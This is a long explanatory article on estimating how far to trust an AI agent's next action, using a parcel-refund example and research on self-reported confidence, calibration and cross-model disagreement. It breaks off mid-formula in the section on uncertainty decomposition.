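# Disagreement between two language models as a confidence signal for agent decisions

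## Agent steps and the signals that say when to trust them

Cross-model disagreement is a method for estimating how far to trust an AI agent's next action. Two independently trained language models receive the same situation, and each proposes an action. If the proposals differ in meaning, the software running the agent treats the action as doubtful and can hold it back to check something or ask a person. The method comes from uncertainty quantification, a field that tries to measure how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Researchers in that field have mostly studied single questions with single answers. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that the field must now move to agents, whose mistakes can be costly bookings, altered databases or irreversible commands.

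A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, such as tool calls or messages, and receiving their results. A tool call is a structured request to other software that contains a function's name and its arguments, such as an order number. A step is one decision by the agent, consisting of the context given to the model (its instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier calls) and the single action it chooses. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and results in one attempt at a task.

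In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as a starting state s₀ followed by alternating actions and observations: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on. A confidence signal is a number c(aₜ, hₜ₋₁) for the action aₜ given hₜ₋₁, the history before step t. That history leaves out part of the world. In Oh and colleagues' formulation, the agent can learn about the system's database only through tool calls, so what it reports at the end may differ from what it has done. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight, where the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

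### The parcel example

A customer tells an online shop that their parcel never arrived. The shop's agent can refund the order, check the carrier's delivery record, or ask the customer for the order number. This invented example is close to *τ-bench* (2024), a published test of customer-service agents. The test's retail half includes tools for fetching order details and for handing the customer over to a human. *CAST* (2026) counts 15 tools in that half, 7 of which write to the shop's database. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), typical failures on τ-bench include giving the customer wrong information, breaking a policy such as the refund rules, and misunderstanding what the customer wants.

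*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into asking the user, searching without changing anything, taking an action that can be undone, and taking one that cannot. Of the three options here, asking for the order number is a question to the user and checking the carrier's record is a search, so both are harmless. Whether a refund is reversible depends on the shop. This example treats it as irreversible because the shop would need the customer's cooperation to get the money back.

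When a chatbot wrongly tells a customer "you are owed a refund", someone at the shop can still decline to pay, but an agent that wrongly issues the refund has already moved the money. It has also changed the order record, which the agent treats as fact in every later step. If the customer writes again about the same order, the agent finds it marked as refunded and bases its response on that. If the order number was off by one digit, the money went to a stranger and the original complaint is still open.

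Younesi (2026) notes in *Do I Need the Cloud?* that one wrong function name or identifier can make an entire trajectory fail, whereas a nearly correct answer in prose may still be useful. In his test on 100 scripted office tasks, averaging about four steps each, a small model chose the right action 70.5% of the time but completed only 48.0% of the tasks. The damage from an error also depends on how easily the agent can recover. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong recipient. Two trajectories can be equally likely to fail but call for very different amounts of caution.

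This is a reason to decide whether to trust the agent at each step rather than once at the start. Younesi compared choosing the model once per request with choosing again after every tool result, sending 30% of actions to a stronger model in both cases. The agent completed 57% of tasks under the first policy and 69% under the second, with a 95% interval on the difference of 2 to 22 points. The models all came from one family, so the size of the gap may differ for others. The parcel case also suggests that choosing at each step works better, since the request looks easy until the carrier's record shows "delivered".

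### Four sources of a confidence signal

The most direct confidence signal is self-report, in which the software asks the model how likely its action is to be right and the model answers with a number or a phrase. This works with any model that returns text, and it adds either a few tokens to the call that produces the action or one short extra call. The stated confidence tends to be too high.

At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it chose. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) test three summaries of these token probabilities: the probability of the full sequence, perplexity (which corrects for length), and the average across positions of entropy, which is high where many tokens were plausible. For the parcel agent, a flat distribution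 over the digits of the order number would be a warning that the model is guessing at the argument. These measures require no extra model call, but Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models used for hard agent tasks do not consistently return probabilities.

Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same context can produce different actions. Repeated sampling runs the step several times and counts how often the answers match, a measure known as self-consistency. It needs only the model's text output, but taking k samples requires k − 1 extra calls at every step. In *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026), the agent executes the action if all samples agree; otherwise, a vote or another call to the model decides. Repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes every time. Kimia Hamidieh, who works on the problem at MIT,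 said in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that when one system gives the same answer repeatedly, "that doesn't mean the answer is necessarily correct".

Her remedy is to ask a different model, which is the remaining source of a signal. A second, independently trained model receives the same step as the acting model, the one whose action will go ahead unless something stops it. The signal is the difference in meaning between their proposals. Both models need only return text. The method takes at least one extra call per step, to a model that the operator must also be able to run or rent. It need not take more calls than repeated sampling: *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one. It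 mostly used small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its tasks were question answering, summarisation, translation and mathematics, not agent steps.

Self-report, token probabilities and repeated sampling all use only the acting model. If that model has firmly learned something false about how carriers record a delivery, all three can indicate high confidence even when its decision is wrong. A second model helps only to the extent that it hasn't learned the same falsehood.

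### What "live" means

In a live comparison, both models run at decision time on the same context, and neither sees the other's proposal. In the parcel case, both receive the shop's rules, the customer's message and the tool results so far. Suppose the acting model proposes a refund and the second model proposes checking the carrier's record. The software compares the two proposals before any refund is issued.

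Several related methods use two models but don't fit this description. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run the first model's finished answer through a second model and measure how improbable the answer's tokens are under that second model. This takes a single pass and generates no text, so it needs little compute, but it requires the second model's token probabilities and yields no alternative action. In Younesi's system, the stronger model receives the small model's proposed action and the evidence of the small model's uncertainty. A model that has read "refund" may go along with it, so agreement here is weaker evidence than agreement between two models that haven't seen each other's proposals.

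Piatrashyn and colleagues have their larger model reason from scratch, but they call it only when the small model's token probabilities indicate uncertainty, and they then accept its action unconditionally. A mistaken refund that the small model proposed with high confidence would never reach the larger model. Live comparison catches some of these cases, but it requires a second call on the many steps where nothing was wrong.

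### Ranking and calibration

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. It can rank actions well, giving wrong ones lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing. A signal can also be calibrated, which means that among all actions with confidence p, a share p are right. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where Y is 1 for a right action and c is the stated confidence.

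The parcel agent proposes a refund in each of ten example conversations. Seven of the refunds are right, and three are wrong because the parcel had arrived. The scores below are invented.

| Confidence score | Refund right? | Share of cases kept, down to this row | Error rate among cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.96 | yes | 40% | 0% |
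| 0.95 | yes | 50% | 0% |
| 0.94 | yes | 60% | 0% |
| 0.93 | yes | 70% | 0% |
| 0.92 | no | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.91 | no | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.90 | no | 100% | 30% |

Seven right cases and three wrong ones make 21 pairs, and in all 21 the wrong case has the lower confidence, so the AUROC is 1. Calibration is poor. The average score is 0.945, which implies about half an error in ten refunds, and there are three. (Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration; suppose the same pattern repeats over thousands.)

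The last two columns present a risk-coverage curve as a table, showing the error rate among the cases kept against the share of cases kept. Letting every refund through gives an error rate of 30%. Holding back the two least confident lowers the rate to 12.5%, and holding back three lowers it to zero, so holding back more cannot reduce it further. The curve leaves out the work that follows when an agent holds back a refund, since somebody still has to check the record or write to the customer. Lin and colleagues list the harm from stopping midway through a task among the things the curve ignores.

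Poor calibration causes harm when someone reads the scores as probabilities. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 40 euros, and checking the carrier's record, which always shows whether the refund is correct, costs 5. Checking saves money on average whenever the chance of error exceeds one in eight. Read as probabilities, none of the ten scores indicates a risk that high, so the agent checks nothing and the shop loses 120 euros. Checking the three lowest-scoring decisions would have cost 15. Younesi warns of a similar problem with budgets, where a signal that ranks failures well but is miscalibrated can send more steps to the expensive model than the operator planned.

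Given enough past cases with known outcomes, the operator can repair this kind of fault by mapping each score to the success rate observed near it. This mapping keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't repair bad ranking. A signal that gives every refund a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases but has an AUROC of 0.5, so the operator can't use it to choose which refund to check.

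Swapping two outcomes in the table, so that the refund at 0.99 is wrong and the one at 0.92 is right, lowers the AUROC to 14 out of 21, or 0.67. The error rate is still 12.5% with eight cases kept, but it now rises as the agent keeps fewer, to 20% with five and 100% with one. The refund at 0.99 is a confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently or with high stated confidence. Any threshold on this score that removes it also removes every other case.

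Published AUROCs for agents are closer to 0.67 than to 1. Piatrashyn and colleagues collected 2,411 steps from a text game of household chores and had another language model label each one right or wrong. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 when computed over the action and 0.60 when computed over the reasoning before it. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, repeated whole runs of four models on 200 questions that require searching for facts. Variation between runs detected failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed kept 54 to 62% of the questions, with 87 to 88% accuracy, which gives one measured point on each model's risk-coverage curve.

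The setting closest to the parcel example gives the weakest results. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Oh and colleagues averaged a score based on token probabilities over each whole conversation and used it to predict failure. The AUROC was 0.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.47 for Kimi-K2.5, where 0.50 is chance. Averaging can hide one low-confidence refund among a dozen routine lookups, so these figures may understate how well the same probabilities would predict failure at the refund step itself.

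## Why a model's own report of confidence falls short

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that self-report is the most practical confidence signal for agents on commercial models because it needs neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling. Matsnev objects to the cost of repeated sampling, but calling a second model adds cost too, so cross-model disagreement must improve on self-report enough to justify the extra call.

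### How to ask

The usual method is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 alongside its action. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents report this number with every tool call. They also tried having the agent write it before the tool call and asking for it in a separate call after the step. The results followed the same pattern all three ways. Another method is to give the model a statement, ask it to answer only "T" or "F", and use the probability it assigned to "T" as its confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this for forecasting questions in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. Unlike asking for a written number, this method requires access to token probabilities.

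The request also has to specify what the confidence number refers to. The parcel agent could estimate the chance that the refund is correct, or the chance that the whole conversation ends correctly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, chooses the eventual outcome, arguing that a long task has many valid routes and "correct" is ill-defined for a single step. That is reasonable for an agent looking for a mug in a simulated house, but less so for a refund, which is right or wrong whatever happens next. Most of the agent studies below score confidence against the outcome of the whole task, so they provide only indirect evidence about confidence in a single action.

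How often a model overstates its confidence also depends on the format of its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compared three formats on scenarios where the model should have expressed uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it gave a number, with 5 meaning "certain". The high rate for numbers is a problem because software needs a number to compare with a threshold.

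### Agents that rate their own code

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured self-reported confidence on long coding tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix or extend real software projects, with changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same base model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the project but not run the tests.

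Kaddour and colleagues gave the estimating agent only the task and the code before the attempt. During the attempt, they gave it the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, they gave it the finished change and told it either to judge whether the change was correct or to look for bugs in it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
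| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate is far above the share of tasks solved. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of estimates on solved tasks were below 0.3.

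Inflated confidence estimates would still be useful if they were lower for failed tasks than for solved ones, but the AUROC of estimates made after an ordinary review was barely above chance. Estimates made before the attempt separated failed from solved tasks slightly better for all three models, even though the agent had less information. This difference may be noise, because Gemini solved only 22 tasks and the 95% interval for the AUROC of Claude's estimates before the attempt runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

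During the attempt, Claude's and GPT's confidence estimates fell on solved and failed tasks alike. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The averages for solved and failed tasks stayed within five points of each other, so an operator who stopped every run in which confidence dropped would have stopped good and bad runs at similar rates. Only Gemini got better at ranking solved tasks above failed ones during the attempt, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

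Telling the agent to look for bugs helped more. It cut the share of failed tasks that received a confidence score of 0.7 or higher from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave 85% confidence to a plausible one-line fix that failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another function would drop the new field from the output.

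How much of this gain comes from better distinguishing failed tasks from solved ones depends on the model. The bug-hunting instruction lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, though the difference between failed and solved tasks is not statistically significant for either model. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 or 12 points on both, so they were no better at separating failures from successes. Estimates can be lowered with less computation by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed success rates. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews and measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups similar estimates and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across groups, weighted by group size. The ECE was 0.30 with bug-hunting and 0.01 with Platt scaling.

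Collecting self-reports from several models didn't fix the problem. Before the attempt, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. These figures don't show how often the three models would have written the same code, which is closer to what semantic disagreement measures.

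Having a different model review the finished work also gave no clear improvement. On 25 cases, GPT rated changes made by GPT at 74% on average and those made by Gemini at 51%, but its AUROC on Gemini's changes was only 0.39. In this tiny sample, the more sceptical reviewer wasn't visibly more accurate.

### Small models and missing numbers

Operators who want a cheap or private agent often choose a small model, whose stated confidence can be less reliable. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For their main comparison, they gave five of these models five tests in five different wordings and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the models got 16 to 29% of answers right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points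 above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average probability they had assigned to their chosen answers.

On the four easier tests, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The two differed more where the models were mostly wrong, which is where an operator most needs a warning. The tests use single exam questions, so for agents they show only how small models tend to respond when asked for a number.

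Models sometimes fail to give a confidence score that software can read. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable score in only 0.2% of its answers on a sentiment test and 0.6% on a news test, although most other wordings worked. An agent's software needs a rule for steps without a score, and Hathidara's software fills in 0.5. On recorded runs from WebShop, a simulated shopping site, his untrained 7-billion-parameter model produced a correctly formatted number in only 8% of samples, so nearly all of its confidence scores were the default 0.5.

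*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A confidence score that rarely varies is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence and behaviour

Developers usually measure calibration on fixed sets of questions. Pal and colleagues checked whether confidence measured that way matches how a model behaves when it can act. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

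In one experiment, models stated their beliefs about forecasting questions, then saw a prediction market's odds and had to bet in line with those beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side it had favoured, and most of the GPT models' bets went against their stated views. Some of these reversals could be sensible, because market odds are evidence and a model might revise its beliefs after seeing them.

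The results of a trivia experiment are harder to explain away, and its setup is closer to the parcel agent's situation. The models could answer from memory or call a search tool. They were told that the tool was reliably correct and that they should use it only when unsure. A consistent model would search more often as its confidence fell. For most models this relationship was only moderate, and for Mistral Small's written confidence it was close to zero. A shop's agent with the same fault might, when asked, report 40% confidence that a refund is correct and still issue it without opening the carrier's record.

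Across all the experiments, good calibration on fixed questions hardly predicted consistent behaviour, with an average rank correlation of 0.17 over the seven models. This is a reason not to choose an agent's model by its calibration score on a question set. The gap between calibration and behaviour matters less if the software checks the model's reported confidence and blocks the refund itself, since the model then doesn't have to act on its reported confidence.

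### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation, given in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that stated confidence is generated text like any other. A model trained on human writing has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they turn out to be right. The paper argues for this but doesn't test it. Research summarised in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* suggests that models do more than imitate. They appear to compute a confidence value while generating an answer and retrieve it when asked, and this value contains information that the token probabilities lack. Miao and Ungar (2026), described in the same summary, found that a model's internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence are geometrically orthogonal, meaning that one can change without the other. A model could therefore have useful information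 about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of internal components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not its answer is correct. Altering ten of them greatly improved calibration. Intervening inside the model is the most direct test of a mechanism, so this is good evidence of where in the model confidence is inflated, but it doesn't explain why training produced those components.

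Overconfidence may come partly from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Wired for Overconfidence* raises this only as a possibility, because it examined only models that had been through this stage. It cites earlier findings that training on human preferences can worsen stated overconfidence, and that the resulting assistants are often more overconfident than the models they came from. *DualStake* (2026) notes that post-training can also leave token probabilities, the alternative to stated confidence, poorly aligned with real uncertainty, and that stated confidence was often better calibrated in earlier work.

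Matsnev suggests, but did not test, that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. A case from Kaddour and colleagues partly fits. Before an attempt at one task, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45% and named the main risk, that the right setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewing agent, shown a plausible but wrong solution, gave 82%. The reviewer hadn't written that solution, so the case shows the effect of plausible-looking work more than a tendency to defend one's own choice. Evidence that models favor their own work is mixed, since GPT and Gemini both preferred GPT's changes to Gemini's.

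A growing context doesn't appear to be the main cause of overconfidence in agents, though Matsnev cites a survey proposing that it inflates confidence. GPT's and Claude's average estimates fell as the coding tasks went on, and in Li and colleagues' research tasks average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. Neither study varied the length of the context while holding everything else fixed, so a growing context may still inflate confidence.

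### Where self-report works

Li and colleagues have the strongest results in favour of asking a model how confident it is. They gave five open models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, search and page-reading tools and tested them on three sets of hard research questions. The confidence the models stated at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. However, it was poorly calibrated, averaging 65% when the agents succeeded 31% of the time.

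For two of the models, the comparison also included ten measures of variation across eight complete runs. The model's stated confidence was a better signal than all ten on BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web, and on its Chinese counterpart, and it took about an eighth of the compute. Some of the ten did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Agreement is therefore not always a better signal than self-report, although these results cover only agreement between runs of the same model.

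A model's stated confidence is of limited use for single decisions because it is less informative early in a task. Halfway through the research tasks, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work by running commands on a computer, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Both ranges are well above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of finished code. One possible reason is that the Terminal-Bench agents had seen their own commands succeed or fail, while the code reviewers couldn't run anything. If so, self-report is most useful after the environment has given the agent some feedback, but with a decision such as a refund, that feedback comes too late to inform the decision.

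In *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a web agent finishes its search, gives an answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and tries again if the score is below a threshold, up to ten times. The scores were far too high, since at most 53% of answers rated 90 to 94 were correct. But accuracy was near zero for answers rated below 70 and more than double the average for those rated above 95. Ou and colleagues therefore based the threshold on measured accuracy rather than the scores' literal meaning. Using a separate set of questions, they set it at the lowest score above which accuracy improved by a chosen percentage.

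OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 33.8% of BrowseComp right with a single attempt and 47.5% with a majority vote over ten attempts. With the best version of the confidence rule, in which the agent also saw its rejected answers and was asked for a different one, it reached 54.5% with an average of 3.9 attempts. But with DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions, the ten-attempt vote scored 59.9% and the best confidence rule 59.2%, though the rule needed only 3.4 attempts. Trying again suits web research because reading a page changes nothing, whereas the parcel agent can't take back a refund and start over.

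Evidence on the newest closed models is thinner. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) asked five systems, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, to judge 997 claims that users had submitted to the fact-checking platform Lenz. The systems gave 76% of their verdicts a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, yet their verdicts were not unanimous on 63% of the claims. Jordanov is Lenz's chief executive and his co-authors are students. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in showing that one model's verdict isn't enough.

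The preprint concludes that confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether the models will agree, but its own data show less disagreement when confidence was high. Verdicts differed by two or more steps on the five-point scale for 23% of claims overall. That fell to 3% for the 451 claims where all five models rated their confidence 9 or 10, and rose to 54% where the lowest rating was 6 or less. These groups are based on the lowest of five models' ratings, so the results don't show how informative one model's rating is. The preprint also has no correct verdicts to compare against, so it can't show whether more confident verdicts are more likely to be right.

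### Training confidence on outcomes

A model can also learn to give better numbers. Hathidara trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. After each attempt, every step's confidence c earned 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

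1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. Exaggeration in either direction lowers it.

In live runs of a household text game, four versions of this training cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of the reduction came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8 and 16%. A program that reported the same low confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero.

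The gain in ranking was smaller. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and over whole episodes a score based only on the step number did at least as well as the trained confidence. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty, and found no detectable improvement. The agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. In the shop, a similar agent would learn that missing-parcel complaints are harder than address changes, but would get no better at spotting which refund is the mistake. In a second text game, the training did help distinguish failing attempts from successful ones at the same task, mostly at the first step.

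### Recalibrate, combine or replace

Recalibrating a model's stated confidence is worth doing even when the numbers don't separate right decisions from wrong ones, but it can't supply that separation. Suppose the parcel agent states 0.95 for each of 100 refunds and 30 of them are wrong. As before, a wrong refund costs 40 euros, and a check costs 5 and always finds the error. At 0.95, the expected loss from an unchecked refund is only 2 euros, so the shop checks nothing and loses 1,200 euros. Past cases would show that refunds stated at 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, and the shop would then check every refund and pay 500 euros. A signal that picked out the 30 bad refunds would reduce the cost to 150 euros, but recalibration can't pick them out because all 100 refunds have the same stated confidence.

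How much recalibration helps therefore depends on how well the original confidence scores rank successes above failures. A web research agent's final confidence ranks well, so correcting the scale or choosing a good threshold captures most of its value. GPT's code reviews had an AUROC of 0.58, and Platt scaling made them almost perfectly calibrated but no better at identifying failures. The past cases used to fit the correction must also resemble the new ones. Changing the prompt's wording changes the reported confidence, and sometimes whether the model reports one at all, so an operator who edits the prompt should expect to refit the correction.

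Combining signals should help where recalibration can't, but the results so far are mixed. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on stated confidence together with four token-probability measures, and the combination did not beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, had more success by replacing stated confidence. They computed 48 statistics from the token probabilities of an entire run and fitted a simple model to predict success from them. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence, and the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.10. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The method needs token probabilities and labelled past runs, and it scores a run after the run has finished.

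There is little reason to discard a model's self-reported confidence altogether, since it takes only a few tokens and can rank answers at the end of a research task better than several methods that use more compute. But there is a much stronger case against letting it alone decide whether an agent acts, particularly before an irreversible action, when the agent hasn't yet seen any result that could reveal a mistake. Adding the acting model's token probabilities or repeated samples may not help there, since all of these signals can reflect the same mistake.

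## What disagreement between two models measures

Two models may propose different actions because the instructions allow both, because the acting model lacks some knowledge, or because the second model is wrong. Researchers usually sort these causes into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues based their measure of cross-model disagreement on this division, though the measure works better than the division itself.

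### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the task itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, stresses the importance of telling the two apart, which is impossible with a single probability.

In language, aleatoric uncertainty often arises because several responses are equally valid or a phrase has more than one meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with the epistemic uncertainty of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language that was rare in its training data. More text in that language would reduce the uncertainty. In the shop, when a customer with two open orders writes only "my parcel never arrived",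 the agent's uncertainty about which order to look up is aleatoric. If the agent can't interpret a carrier's status code, its uncertainty is epistemic.

The usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task independently. If the task is partly random, every model should learn the same spread of answers. If the training data contain too little information about a case, the models' answers differ. Variation within each model therefore counts as aleatoric, and variation between models counts as epistemic.

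Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the standard formula, which uses entropy. If a model chooses action j with probability pⱼ, its entropy is H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ. This is 0 bits when the model always chooses the same action and 1 bit when it splits evenly between two. For M models with distributions p₁ to p_M and average distribution p̄,

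H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model.

Training several large language models for this purpose is far too expensive for most operators. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), there is also no tractable way to estimate the mutual information between the answer and a single model's parameters at this scale. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid both problems by using models that different developers have already trained. These models differ in their data and post-training as well as in random details of training, so they can disagree for reasons that the members of a classical ensemble wouldn't.

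### Deriving the measure from similarity

Let A be the acting model and B the second model. Let s(x, y) be the similarity in meaning between answers x and y, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for equivalent. S(A, A) is the average similarity between two independent answers from A to the same input, and S(A, B) is the same average for one answer from A and one from B.

A's aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is one minus its similarity to itself:

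AU = 1 − S(A, A).

This is self-consistency turned around, so a model that always gives the same answer has an AU of 0.

For epistemic uncertainty (EU), Hamidieh and colleagues imagine an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution for the input. A's EU is the amount by which its similarity to itself exceeds its similarity to the ideal model. Nobody has the ideal model, so they substitute a set of other models and assume that their average matches the true distribution. With B as the only other model,

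EU = S(A, A) − S(A, B).

Total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. S(A, A) cancels, leaving

TU = AU + EU = 1 − S(A, B).

TU is therefore the average difference in meaning between an answer from A and an answer from B. A live comparison of two proposed actions estimates this average.

Using other models in place of the ideal model matters most when there is only one other model. EU then measures whether A matches B, and B may be the one that is wrong. If A correctly proposes a refund and B wrongly proposes checking the carrier's record, A's EU is as high as it would be if A were wrong and B right.

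### Four parcel cases

Suppose each model can either refund the order or check the carrier's record, and let s be 1 if both models choose the same action and 0 if they don't.

| Behaviour of the two models | AU of A | TU | EU of A | EU of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always refunds, B always checks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both refund half the time and check half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
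| A always refunds, B refunds half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When model A always refunds and model B always checks, repeated sampling of A shows no uncertainty, but total uncertainty (TU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) are both at their maximum. The method is meant to detect this case. When both models split evenly between refunding and checking, two draws from A match half the time, and so do a draw from A and a draw from B. EU is therefore 0, even though A is equally likely to choose either action.

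When both models always refund, all the measures are 0 whether or not the customer is owed the money.

The last row shows that EU, unlike TU, depends on which model is acting. A always chooses the same action but matches B only half the time, so its EU is 0.5. B matches A exactly as often as it matches itself, so its EU is 0 although the two models behave differently. EU can also be negative. If B refunds 80% of the time and checks 20%, two draws from B match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a draw from B matches A with probability 0.80, so B's EU is 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12.

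Hamidieh and colleagues state in an appendix that their divergence is zero only when the two models' distributions match. The last row of the table is a counterexample. The claim is true if both models are equally self-consistent, a condition added in a later lemma in the same appendix. The lemma also shows that EU can't exceed the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A high EU therefore always reflects a difference in behaviour, but an EU of zero doesn't prove that the models behave alike.

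### How many draws each quantity needs

The table uses exact probabilities, which an operator doesn't have. The live comparison that uses the fewest model calls draws one action from each model and records 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The average over many repetitions is TU, so a single result is an unbiased but very coarse estimate of it. A single result contains no information about AU, because measuring how much A varies takes at least two draws from A.

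A single observed disagreement is therefore compatible with three of the four cases. The models always disagree when A always refunds and B always checks, and they disagree half the time when both split evenly or when only B does. Sampling a second action from A helps somewhat in telling these cases apart. If it differs from the first, A is undecided, but if it matches, A may still be undecided, because a model that splits evenly repeats itself half the time.

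Estimating AU from only a few draws also introduces a bias. With n answers r₁ to rₙ from A, Hamidieh and colleagues compute

AU = 1 − (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, rⱼ),

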